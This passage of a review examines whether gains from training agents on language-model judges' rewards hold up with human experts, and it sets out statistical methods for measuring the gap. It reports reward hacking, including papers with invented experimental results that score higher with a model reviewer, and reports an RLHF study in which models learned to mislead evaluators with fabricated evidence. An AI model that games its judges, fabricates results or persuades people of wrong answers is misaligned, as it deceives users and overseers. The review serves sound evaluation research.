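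GPT-4.1 then graded the reports on four measures:

- whether the report contains the one to three facts that the experts had recorded
- whether it cites the type of evidence that the question asks for
- what share of its cited claims the sources support
- whether it relates at least two sources to each other.

DR Tulu beat Qwen3-8B with the same search tools on all four measures. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro with search recovered more of the experts' facts than DR Tulu, but DR Tulu was competitive with them on the other three measures.

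The first measure is the most useful of the four as a check on judge-based training, because the experts had settled the facts beforehand and a grader that compares a report with a known fact has less room for preferences about style. But the measure only checks whether the report mentions the fact, and a report can do that without reaching the right conclusion. Shao and colleagues print a report on a variant linked to a rare form of migraine. The question offers three possible mechanisms: the protein stops working, it becomes harmfully overactive, or the faulty copy interferes with the healthy one. The report names overactivity as the most likely, then adds that the other two may also contribute. A doctor would have to decide how much weight to give that hedge, while a grader looking for a mention could find any of the three.

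The comparison also combines the effects of two kinds of training. The final DR Tulu is Qwen3-8B trained on about 16,000 example reports and answers, most of them from GPT-5, and with 4,000 updates on judges' rewards. The improvement on the experts' questions could come from either. The improvement is evidence that the whole training process taught the agent something useful about an unfamiliar field, but we can't use it to calculate a gain gap for reinforcement learning.

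### Expert ratings of Step-DeepResearch

The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter agent from StepFun, a Chinese AI company. StepFun trained the agent by reinforcement learning, with rewards from a judge that works through a checklist. Experts then compared the agent's reports with those of other systems on ADR-Bench, a benchmark StepFun built because it considered existing ones too far from what users need, especially in Chinese. The tasks include commercial research, policy analysis and software engineering.

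StepFun converted the experts' verdicts into Elo ratings. Step-DeepResearch was rated higher than larger general models such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.6, and higher than the research agents Kimi-Researcher and MiniMax Agent Pro. StepFun also describes it as a rival to OpenAI's and Google's research agents. The agent scored 61.42 on ResearchRubrics, where LLM judges normally apply human-written criteria. StepFun calls this result comparable to those of OpenAI's and Google's agents.

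The two results roughly agree on where the agent ranks. No level gap can be calculated from them, because one is a percentage of criteria met, the other is a rating relative to rivals, and the tasks were different. The rating is evidence against the worry that training on a judge's checklist produces reports that score well only with judges. If experts had found the reports bloated or unreliable, the agent would probably not have beaten larger models.

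It is unclear how much of the experts' approval was due to the checklist reward, because the agent had already gone through two stages of training. In the first, it learned from reports written by people, including financial analyses and academic surveys, each paired with a research task. StepFun created the tasks by having a language model read each finished report and infer an assignment that could have led to it. The agent also learned from records of a fact-checking process in which several cooperating programs split a passage into claims, searched for evidence on each and gave a verdict. In the second stage, it practised following a given outline and format.

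Each of these could make a report more convincing to an expert. Elo ratings depend only on comparisons between the entrants, so the experts would also have to compare the final agent with the version from just before reinforcement learning to isolate the effect of the checklist reward.

### A paper writer and its simulated reviewers

An older system is a purer case of circular evaluation. In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write machine-learning papers and rewarded them with scores from another model, CycleReviewer. They had trained CycleReviewer on the reviews of 4,189 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. CycleReviewer imitates several reviewers of the same paper, from the harshest to the kindest, and averages their scores, which range from 1 to 10.

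CycleResearcher wrote three papers for each of about 4,000 lists of references, and CycleReviewer scored them. Weng and colleagues paired the highest- and lowest-scoring papers from each list and trained CycleResearcher to favor the higher-scoring one. They repeated the process with the updated model, using a third of the data in each round.

In simulated review, the resulting papers averaged 5.36, compared with 5.24 for preprints by human researchers and 5.69 for accepted conference papers. CycleReviewer gave these scores and had also supplied the training rewards. The 0.12 lead over the preprints could therefore reflect better papers, or only papers closer to the kind CycleReviewer scores highly.

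The main evidence for CycleReviewer's reliability is that its predictions of papers' scores had an average error 26.89% smaller than those of individual human reviewers. But a smaller average error doesn't prove that it can tell good papers from bad ones. Suppose papers' true scores have a standard deviation of 1.0, a single reviewer's errors have a standard deviation of 1.5, and both are normally distributed. The reviewer is then off by 1.2 points on average. A program that gives every paper the average score is off by only 0.8, a third less, without distinguishing between papers at all. CycleReviewer may do much more than such a program. The test also used papers that people had submitted to the conference, not papers from a policy that had trained on CycleReviewer's scores.

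Selecting papers by their scores, during or after training, adds further pressure. If scores are normally distributed, the best of three papers will on average score 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 about 2.5. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.4 points. Reporting only the best of three papers would then raise the average score by 0.34 without any training, and reporting the best of 100 would raise it by 1.0. By the rule from Gao and colleagues' work, if half the variation in scores comes from the reviewer's errors, only half of either increase would reflect better papers. It would be unfair to compare papers selected this way with unselected human preprints, since even the 0.34-point increase is nearly three times CycleResearcher's lead over the preprints.

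A more basic problem is that the experimental results in CycleResearcher's papers are invented. Weng and colleagues state openly that they had the model make up results to speed up training, rather than run the experiments. CycleReviewer is given only the text, so a paper may earn a higher score by inventing a larger improvement over earlier methods. An expert who doesn't know the results are invented can make the same mistake unless they ask for the code and data, since well-invented numbers look real. Even a perfect match between CycleReviewer's scores and experts' scores would therefore not make the papers good research.

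## What experts say about writing that judges reward

Readers who doubt a claim in a research report can check the source it cites, but disagreements about stories, essays and greetings mostly can't be settled this way. For example, *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (Wei, Lu and colleagues, 2025) includes a greeting that wishes a patient surgery as gentle as a spring breeze. A language model told to find merits praised the comparison as poetic, while another told to find faults objected that it made light of a serious procedure.

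A judge's scores for writing partly reflect taste, which makes its errors harder to identify. If a judge and an expert disagree about a simile, the disagreement may just reflect a difference in taste, whereas at least one of them must be wrong if they disagree about how many patients a trial had. A developer has to decide whose taste the scores should match, and a judge's rate of agreement with "human preferences" means little until we know whose preferences they are. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two language-model judges preferred the trained model in nearly every writing comparison, but this doesn't show that human readers would prefer it too.

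### Reddit voters, students and professional writers

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) takes its human preferences from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where members post stories in response to prompts and vote for the ones they like. In each of the benchmark's 2,480 pairs of stories, the loser has at most three quarters of the winner's upvotes, and the winner was posted later, so it did not win by having more time to collect votes. The more popular story had been longer in 65% of pairs, so Fein and colleagues also balanced the lengths.

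Ten language models with no special training for the task picked the winner in anywhere from 58% of pairs (Llama 3.1 8B) to 73% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), where guessing would give 50%. Small models that Fein and colleagues trained on 43,827 other Reddit pairs reached 78%, but only 72% when such a model had to write out its reasoning first.

These preferences come from Reddit voters, who, according to the paper, tend to be male, educated and middle-aged. Their votes can reflect social motives as well as quality. When Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs, they found that the winners often had an unexpected twist or a clever punchline, which a literary editor might value less.

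Another test by Fein and colleagues is closer to what a training judge does. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and one of the specially trained judges picked the best and worst for each prompt. Crowd-workers in the United States and Britain then compared the two. They preferred the story the judge had picked as best 57% of the time and the one it had picked as worst 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on these pairs. The 57% can't be compared directly with the 78%, because individual crowd-workers' preferences vary more than vote totals do. But people should have found it easiest to agree with the judge on these pairs, because they came from the two extremes of a large set.

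Agreement between people and a language-model judge can look better when both use the judge's criteria. In *LLM Review*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) had nine students rate short science-fiction stories with the same five-part rubric as GPT-4o. The students' average ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.61 to 0.69. A shared rubric removes much of the disagreement about what to value. The researchers also warn that professional writers might rate the stories differently.

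*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) cites *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2024) for the finding that LLM judges of creative writing agree poorly with professional writers. That finding, like the expert studies of research reports, doesn't measure a gain from training.

### Greetings that people graded before and after training

Wei and colleagues, most of whom work at the Chinese technology company Baidu, had people grade a model before and after training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO to write Chinese greetings, using a reward of 1 if the training judge called a greeting good and 0 if it did not. To refine the judge's prompt, they had another model write bad greetings that were hard to recognise, and used feedback to revise the prompt whenever the judge missed one. They also used greetings with known labels to correct the prompt.

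The resulting judge was lenient. In a test on 1,000 greetings that were popular with users and 1,000 that were not, it accepted 97.7% of the popular ones and about 27% of the unpopular ones (the second figure is calculated from its published precision).

The paper calls its human graders experts, but they were 22 employees and interns with graduate-level education and training in the rubric, not professional writers. They worked separately from the research team and scored each greeting from 1 to 3 on language, creativity, emotion, cultural fit and content. A greeting passed if its weighted average was at least 2. The table gives pass rates for greetings for popular occasions, such as Chinese New Year, and less common ones, such as buying a car. The second judge is a group of language-model agents that debate a greeting's merits and were not used to train this model.

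| Greetings | Grader | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular occasions | Training judge | 56.0 | 96.6 | 40.6 |
| Popular occasions | Second judge | 59.2 | 92.4 | 33.2 |
| Popular occasions | Human raters | 57.6 | 95.0 | 37.4 |
| Other occasions | Training judge | 52.8 | 93.4 | 40.6 |
| Other occasions | Second judge | 47.6 | 91.0 | 43.4 |
| Other occasions | Human raters | 53.8 | 92.4 | 38.6 |

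The training judge and the human raters gave the same kind of verdict, so the gains they measured can be compared directly. Those gains differ by 3.2 points for popular occasions and 2.0 for others, which is little compared with gains of nearly 40 points. Every pass rate is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests that each was calculated from 500 greetings, and in a sample that size both differences could be due to chance. The same lenient judge was used for training and grading here, and the human raters confirmed almost the whole gain.

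Greetings, however, are an easy case because they are short and follow conventions. Passing or failing them one at a time also cannot show whether the trained model's greetings have become alike. The raters passed only 50.0% of GPT-4o's greetings for popular occasions, a lower share than for the small untrained model, so the score probably reflects command of the genre more than general writing skill. A version trained only to imitate example greetings, without a judge's rewards, achieved much of the improvement. The human raters passed 90.0% of its greetings for popular occasions and 86.2% for others.

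### Judges that prefer a model's text to the published original

Longer writing gives a judge more ways to make mistakes. *Aligning Autoresearch*, a study by Meta's research laboratory FAIR (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), compared a section of a published computer-science paper with a replacement of about the same length written by a language model. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 served as both writers and judges. When asked to choose the better version, judges preferred the model's in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the combination of writer and judge. When they used rubrics produced by GPT-5.6's instructions, the model's version scored higher every time.

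The rubrics listed the paper's claims, methods and results and gave credit for each one that the section mentioned, so a model could score well by summarizing the whole paper in every section, while the human author lost points for details left out on purpose. RubricHub's medical rubrics have the same weakness, because they mostly check that content is present.

Li and colleagues assume that the published, human-written section is better than the model's. No reader confirmed this for the pairs in the test, so a judge that prefers the model's version is not necessarily wrong. Relying on the same assumption, they had a language model repeatedly revise the instructions for writing rubrics, and kept the revision that most raised the human sections' scores relative to the model's. On five papers not used in the revisions, the human sections' average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0, and the model's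 fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The new rubrics reward selective, concise writing that keeps to the section's purpose.

One result suggests that this procedure learned more than how to recognise human authorship. The human text outscored GPT-5.6's by 1.39 points for well-written papers, 0.95 for papers of medium quality and 0.37 for poor ones. If the rubrics only detected human authors, the lead should have been about the same for all three.

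The improved rubrics still need a capable judge. Four judges used them to score human text and text by Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model. All four scored the human text higher on sections of papers, but only the three stronger judges did so on stories and encyclopedia articles. The weakest judge, Qwen3.5-27B, scored the model's text higher by 0.55 points on stories and 0.39 on encyclopedia articles. A developer who used Qwen3.5-27B as the training judge for stories would therefore reward the qualities that the rubrics were meant to discourage.

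### Experts compare a model before and after training

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B to write paper sections, with a much larger Qwen model as the training judge. After the first round of training, they wrote a second set of rubrics for the remaining faults, trained on both sets, and wrote a third set that they kept out of training. GPT-5.6 graded the results on a scale where the human original scores 10, so a score above 10 means the model's writing did better on the rubrics than the human author's.

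| Model | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Trained on the first rubrics | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| Trained on the first and second | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |

The first round raised the model's score by 2.9 points on the criteria used in training, lowered it by 3.4 points on the second rubrics, and made no difference on the third. The second rubrics exaggerate the loss because they were designed to expose this model's faults. The final model's gain of 1.2 points on the third rubrics is better evidence of improvement because those rubrics were kept out of training and designed to find its weaknesses.

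The researchers who ran the study also compared sections that the untrained and trained models had written for the researchers' own papers. Without knowing which model had written which, they preferred the trained model's version by 16 to 2. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 760 tries. In a similar comparison of story continuations, they preferred the trained model by 19 to 1.

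The researchers in the first comparison judged a writing model before and after judge-based training, and they count as experts because they know their own papers better than anyone. But they also designed the method, and they may have recognised the untrained model's output despite the blinding, since they report that it tended to cram in needless detail. They judged the stories as ordinary readers, not professional writers. No professional writers took part in Wei and colleagues' evaluation either, so neither study shows how a professional writer would rate the change.

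The readers' comparisons support the finding that the writing improved, but they can't confirm by how much, because a count of wins and a rubric score are on different scales. GPT-5.6 scored the model's stories 2.8 before training and 8.2 after, compared with 6.8 for Claude Opus 5. The readers did not compare the trained model with Claude, so only the rubric scores support the claim that a 27-billion-parameter model writes better stories than Claude.

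The rubric also seems to have missed a difference in sentence length that readers might well notice. Training on stories lengthened the average sentence from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the human originals. When Li and colleagues added a reward from a program that measures features such as sentence length, the average fell to 20 words, but the judge's rubric score stayed at 8.2.

### Do writers and judges come to share a taste?

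Judges may prefer machine-written text because the same kind of training shapes both judge and writer. Training that turns a raw language model into an assistant makes its writing more uniform. If that training also makes the model rate uniform writing higher, a judge will favor text from models trained in a similar way. This effect would be broader than self-preference, because the judge and the writer could come from different model families.

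Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this on two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at each stage of training. Both started as base models, learned to imitate example answers, and then learned from ranked pairs of answers with DPO. OLMo-2 then went through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model from each stage wrote very short stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family.

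They measured how predictable a story is by its average *surprise*, the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model assigns to each successive piece of text. The writing became more predictable after training. Measured with a model from the other family, average surprise was 7.0% to 9.2% lower for stories by the trained OLMo-2 models than for those by the base model, and for Zephyr the drop was 24% to 25%.

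To measure taste, they fitted the probability *p* that a judge picks the first of two stories:

$$p = a + b\,\Delta u + c\,\Delta \ell$$

Here $\Delta u$ is the difference in surprise between the stories, and $\Delta \ell$ is the difference in the logarithm of their lengths. A negative *b* means the judge prefers the more predictable story. If training had given the judges this preference, *b* would have become clearly more negative.

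When asked which story was better, OLMo-2's final model preferred the more predictable one only slightly more than its base model did. Its *b*, the change in preference per unit of surprise, went from −0.057 to −0.069. An average pair differed by 0.40 in surprise, so the preference grew from about 2.3 to 2.8 percentage points. Zephyr's *b* moved the other way, from 0.024 to 0.076. The estimates are imprecise because there were only ten story prompts, and the data don't rule out growth of about 5 points in the preference for the more predictable story when a pair differs most in predictability.

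This is evidence against the shared-taste explanation, but only for two small model families. Each pair also contained stories from different training stages, so a preference for predictability is hard to separate from a preference for stories from later models. No judge read stories by its own family, so self-preference remains untested. The result is compatible with *Aligning Autoresearch*, where the judges seem to have preferred machine-written sections more for their coverage than for their predictability.

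A preference for predictable writing would not always be a fault either. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to produce pairs of stories that differed in predictability but not in quality. Making the writer's word choice more random made its stories less predictable, but some stopped making sense. In one, a map shows a river, but the next line implies that the river is missing from it. The two authors read eight pairs blind, including pairs of ordinary stories, and preferred the more predictable story in six.

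### Scrambled stories and literary nonsense

Some judge errors don't depend on taste. Before measuring the judges' preferences, Nik Khah and Bahreini checked whether each judge could distinguish a story from the same words in random order. The table gives the share of 60 pairs in which each judge chose the intact story.

| Judge | Asked which is "more creative" | Asked which is "better" |
|---|---|---|
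| OLMo-2, base | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2, after imitation | 47% | 97% |
| OLMo-2, after DPO | 47% | 98% |
| OLMo-2, final | 48% | 98% |
| Zephyr, base | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr, after imitation | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr, after DPO | 40% | 98% |

Every trained judge failed when asked about creativity. Most tended to choose whichever text came first, but Zephyr after imitation confidently chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual". All the judges passed when asked which text was better, so a developer could avoid this failure by changing one word.

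Larger commercial models can also be fooled by nonsense. The German researcher Christoph Heilig found that OpenAI's GPT models consistently rated "pseudo-literary" nonsense higher, even with their reasoning features on, according to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026). If the texts really are meaningless, almost any reader would call this an error.

Heilig's result is about how finished models rate text and does not establish that OpenAI trained them on an LLM judge's verdicts. A model could also pick up such a weakness from its pretraining text or from human raters' preferences. A policy trained with one of these models as its judge could learn to exploit the weakness regardless of where it came from.

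## How to measure improvement without relying on the training judge

Measuring the gain gap requires only that experts read an agent's reports from before and after training. The hard part is getting enough of their time and using it well.

### Comparing an agent with its earlier self

Two versions of the agent, the last one before reinforcement learning and the final one, answer the same new questions with the same search tools. An expert in each question's subject reads the two reports without knowing which version wrote which, picks the better one, and scores each out of 100. The training judge and a judge from another model family then evaluate the same pairs in the same way.

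| Part of the design | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Starting version from just before reinforcement learning | The agent improved by imitating example reports |
| Same new questions and search tools | One version had easier questions or better sources |
| Hidden identities and random order | Readers expected the trained agent to win, or favoured the first report |
| Experts matched to topics | Readers missed an omission that a specialist would notice |
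| Same pairs and instructions for the judges | Judges and experts disagree because they had different tasks |
| A judge from another family | The whole gap comes from quirks of the training judge |

Experts best match the topics when they write the questions themselves, as Hwang and colleagues had them do in one round. Blinding is harder because, if training has made reports much longer, an expert may guess which one came from the trained agent. It helps to ask for that guess after the verdict. Giving both reports the same layout would hide some clues, but it would also remove part of what training changed.

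Suppose the training judge prefers the trained agent's report in 80% of pairs, the other judge in 70%, and the experts in 60%. The gain gap, measured in win rates, is the 20 points between the training judge and the experts. The other judge's win rate is also 10 points above the experts', which a comparison between the two judges would not reveal.

Random mistakes pull win rates towards 50%. If careful reading would favour the trained agent in 80% of pairs, but experts pick the wrong report a quarter of the time, the agent's win rate with experts is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 65%. A judge that made no mistakes would give 80%, and so would seem to overstate the gain by 15 points. Scores out of 100 are better for measuring the size of the gap, because their random errors average out. But judges and experts must use the scale in the same way, since a judge that spreads its scores twice as widely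 as the experts also shows twice the gain. Wei and colleagues' study of greetings largely avoided this problem by giving people and judges the same pass-or-fail question.

### How many comparisons experts would have to make

If training made no difference, experts would prefer the trained agent in half of the pairs that don't end in a tie. The number of such pairs needed to detect a true win rate *p* is approximately

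$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The hours below assume 45 to 50 minutes per comparison, the average time that Hwang and colleagues report for reading and ranking three reports.

| True win rate | Pairs without a tie | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|
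| 55% | 783 | 587–653 |
| 60% | 194 | 146–162 |
| 70% | 47 | 35–39 |

Detecting a 60% win rate would therefore take roughly 150 hours. Reading two reports instead of three should save time, but ties add to the total. A third of the overall verdicts in DeepRubric-8B's comparison with DR Tulu were ties, and at that rate getting 194 decided pairs would take 291 comparisons. Hwang and colleagues paid their annotators $31 an hour on average, so 150 hours would cost about $4,650. Medical or legal specialists would charge more, but the cost would still be modest for a team that can afford thousands of GPU-hours of training.

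These 194 pairs can show whether experts prefer the trained agent. Only the pairs on which the judge and the expert disagree help to show whether the judge overstates that preference. If their choices were unrelated and the experts' win rate for the trained agent was 60%, 194 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 13 or 14 points between the judge's win rate and the experts'. Detecting a 10-point gap would take about 360 pairs, or fewer if the judge and the experts tend to choose the same reports.

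The formulas also assume that every verdict is independent. If five experts read 39 pairs each, one person's unusual taste affects a fifth of the result. It is better to have many experts read a few pairs each.

### Correcting a large judged sample with a small expert one

Experts don't have to read every report. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many judge scores with a few expert scores. The judge scores all the reports, experts score a random sample of them, and the sample shows how far off the judge is on average. With *J* for the judge's scores, *E* for the experts' and *m* for the number of reports that experts scored, the estimate of the experts' average over all reports is

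$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{J}_{\text{all}} + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(E_i - J_i)$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that, for yes-or-no verdicts, this estimate is unbiased at any sample size. A poor judge makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

In this invented example, both versions of an agent answer 1,000 questions, and experts score both reports on 50 questions chosen at random.

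| | Judge's average, 1,000 questions | Experts minus judge, 50 questions | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 60.0 | −10.2 | 49.8 |
| Trained | 75.0 | −21.6 | 53.4 |
| Gain | 15.0 | −11.4 | 3.6 |

The correction to the gain, −11.4, is the gain gap with its sign reversed. The estimate of the gain gap therefore comes from the 50 questions alone, and the other 950 only help to estimate the expert-reported gain. Suppose the difference between the judge's gain and the experts' gain has a standard deviation of 14 points across questions. The standard error is then 14/√50, or 2.0, and the 95% interval for the gain gap is about 7.5 to 15.3. The corrected gain of 3.6 has a margin of at least 3.9 points, so its interval includes zero. The study would establish that the judge overstated the improvement, but not that the agent had improved.

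Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how much the judge's scores add. It applies to a refined method, PPI++, which gives a less accurate judge less weight. If experts label $N_{\text{lab}}$ of *N* items and the judge's scores correlate with theirs at *ρ*, the result is as precise as one from this many expert labels alone:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1-\rho^2\left(1-\frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{N}\right)}$$

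When experts label 50 of 1,000 outputs and a judge scores all 1,000, a squared correlation (*ρ*²) of 0.4 between their scores makes the 50 labels as informative as 81 labels without the judge. A *ρ*² of 0.2 makes them as informative as 62. Arawjo recommends a *ρ*² of at least 0.4 and at least 30 labels for each version, and advises against using a judge below 0.2. In Han and colleagues' *DEER*, judges' scores for research reports correlated with experts' at 0.63 to 0.73, which gives a *ρ*² of 0.40 to 0.53. When measuring improvement between two versions of an agent, however, the relevant correlation is between the judge's and the experts' score gains on the same question. This correlation may well be lower, because two versions of one agent often differ less than two unrelated agents do.

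The labelled questions must be a random sample, and experts should label both versions' reports on each question. Developers also need to tune the judge's prompt on other data. If they tune it to match these 50 verdicts, the judge will look more accurate than it is, and the correction will be too small.

Judge scores need the correction even when the judge agrees closely with experts. In Arawjo's simulations with five-point ratings, tests on uncorrected judge scores produced the most false findings when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers usually call almost perfect. This is probably because such scores contain little random noise, so a statistical test easily detects the remaining bias, which then looks like a real difference.

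A biased judge can also hide an improvement. Arawjo constructed an example in which a new prompt made an assistant's feedback shorter and raised its true quality by about 1.5 points out of 25, but the judge rewarded length. On 60 items, the judge's scores changed by −0.08. Hand-labelling 15 items for each version changed the estimate to +1.43, with a 95% interval of 0.53 to 2.32. The judge's agreement with the hand labels was 0.83, so it would have passed a conventional check.

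### Why each version of the agent needs its own correction

If experts label only the untrained model's reports to save time, their labels can't correct the judge's estimate of the gain, because the same correction applies to both versions and cancels out. In the invented example, subtracting 10.2 points from both averages gives 49.8 and 64.8. The gain is still 15.0, the same as in the judge's scores.

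Another common correction can make the error worse. The Rogan–Gladen estimator comes from epidemiology, where researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Applied to a judge, it needs two rates: the share of correct answers that the judge accepts ($q_1$) and the share of wrong answers that it rejects ($q_0$). If the judge accepts a share *p* of all answers, the estimated share of correct answers is

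$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

If a developer uses the same rates $q_0$ and $q_1$ for both versions, the estimated gain is the gain measured by the judge divided by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$. For a judge that accepts 80% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones, the divisor is 0.5, so the "correction" doubles the measured gain.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a case in which correcting a judge's scores made a comparison between two real models less accurate. On a set of biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction, using the same error rates for both models, put it 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval entirely below zero. The correction's divisor was 0.38 for Qwen's answers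 but only 0.09 for Gemma's, which means the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. PPI++ with labels from both models correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true gap. Fiedler found the same pattern with a second judge and concludes that even corrected results deserve little trust when a judge is this weak.

The judge's error rates are likely to differ between two versions of one agent, even though the versions are more alike than Gemma and Qwen. Training favours reports whose faults the judge misses, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that the share of false credit rose during training with a weak judge. A developer who wants to use corrected scores to decide when to stop training therefore needs separate expert labels for each version under consideration.

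Dietz makes the same argument about the whole field in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*. Researchers validate a judge on existing systems, but developers then build similar judges into new systems, and the validation no longer holds for those. Dietz concludes that every round of evaluation needs fresh human verdicts on current systems. Old verdicts also stop being an independent check once a developer uses them to improve a training judge, which could happen with the examples in LitJudge's prompt.

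### What cheaper checks can catch

A panel of judges from other model families can catch errors peculiar to the training judge, for far less than experts cost. Adding more judges soon stops helping if they share errors. If, hypothetically, any two judges' errors correlate at 0.6, the average of three judges is only as precise as the average of 1.4 judges with unrelated errors, and the average of nine is only as precise as that of 1.6. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all the judges share equally. Dietz adds that developers can also build panels, varied prompts and hidden labels into their systems, and that these then stop working as safeguards.

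Held-out criteria can reveal harm that the training rubric ignores, but only if they check for something different. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a second set of criteria about content missed the harm. Dietz concedes that people are also finding it harder to write criteria that a language model could not guess. Signals such as the self-internalisation gap can help a developer decide when to stop training, but they don't measure how much the reports have improved.

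Another option is to derive the criteria from source documents. *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to summarise the documents found for each topic and write questions and answers from the summaries. It then merged questions that meant the same thing, discarded implausible answers and selected 20 questions per topic. A separate language-model grader checked how many of these questions each report answered.

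The method was tested on 59 entries to a report-writing track at TREC in 2025. Its ranking of the entries had a Kendall's tau of 0.734 with a ranking based on human-written questions when the same automatic grader marked the reports for both. Tau fell to 0.505 against a ranking in which people wrote the questions and marked the reports. Human-written questions with automatic marking reached 0.578 against that same human ranking, so most of the disagreement seems to come from the marking, not the questions.

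Ten of the entries used Crucible, a system that ran on Llama and builds its reports around questions and answers like those used for grading. When Llama also wrote the grading questions, these entries' scores were inflated, and tau with the ranking from human-written questions fell from 0.734 to 0.319. Claude's questions produced no such inflation, which Li and colleagues attribute to both the use of source documents and the change of model family. But Llama's questions also came from documents, so using documents was not enough to prevent the inflation. The researchers expect that Crucible would gain a similar advantage from Claude's questions if it ran on Claude.

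Circularity may not explain the whole drop, because Llama's questions were also less tailored to the user's request. Rankings based on the two sets of questions agreed equally well with the fully human ranking (tau of 0.505 for each), although Claude's questions ordered the top entries better.

The method also measures only coverage, so a padded report can score well, and these experiments did not take citations into account. Because scores on single topics varied widely, a ranking needs many topics. The experiments compared different systems, so they don't show how well the method would measure one agent's gain from training.

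The easiest step is for a developer to disclose every model that wrote example reports, wrote or revised criteria, gave rewards, read web pages for the agent or graded the results. Other researchers can then choose a judge with fewer links to the training.

Reports of improvement should include the judges' prompts as well as their names. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept a set of answers fixed and changed only the balance of "yes" and "no" among the example verdicts in a judge's prompt. More "yes" examples raised the measured accuracy by 26.8 points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another, without improving agreement with people. More "no" examples had no comparable effect. The experiments used one pair of models, with a single run per setting, but they show that readers need more than a judge's name to interpret its scores. Disclosing these details doesn't correct the scores, though,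 or show what a commercial model learned from undisclosed data.

### When the experts are wrong

Experts are an imperfect standard too. Two annotators in Hwang and colleagues' study agreed on only 55% of pairs, so two or three experts need to read at least some pairs to show how much they differ. Twenty comparisons take about two working days at 45 to 50 minutes each, and Hwang and colleagues' annotators took 90 minutes per comparison when they also had to rate coverage, relevance and citations separately. Tired readers may make more errors, for example by relying on length or the number of citations, which training on a judge's rewards can inflate. Developers can limit how many pairs an expert reads in a day and repeat a few pairs in reverse order to check for consistency.

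More seriously, training can make false claims more convincing to people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on rewards meant to imitate human approval. People then checked answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether a model had chosen the right one of two answers about a long passage. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to check whether a program was correct. The table shows how much approval rose, in percentage points, and how often people accepted a wrong answer.

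| Task | Source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | General chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading | Human verdicts on this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | The two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers were barely more accurate than before, so anyone looking only at approval rates would have wrongly reported an improvement. After training, the reading model defended wrong answers with more convincing made-up evidence and more consistent arguments.

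Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later traced much of this to faults in the training. The code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, by GPT-4o's estimate, and the reward model did not see the passages. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with full passages, a newer model and the general chatbot reward, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human study or retrain in the other two settings, and they accept that training on human feedback can in principle reward misleading answers.

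Their criticism makes the 2024 study weaker evidence about ordinary training on human feedback. But DR Tulu's training had a similar limitation, because its judge applied the rubric without seeing any sources.

Experts comparing two versions of an agent need the cited sources and enough time to open them. Some of the questions should also have settled answers, like the gene-variant questions that Shao and colleagues used, so that developers can count how often experts accept a false claim from each version. If experts accept more false claims from the trained version, the gain they report is too high, and the judge has overstated the true improvement by more than the difference between its reported gain and theirs.
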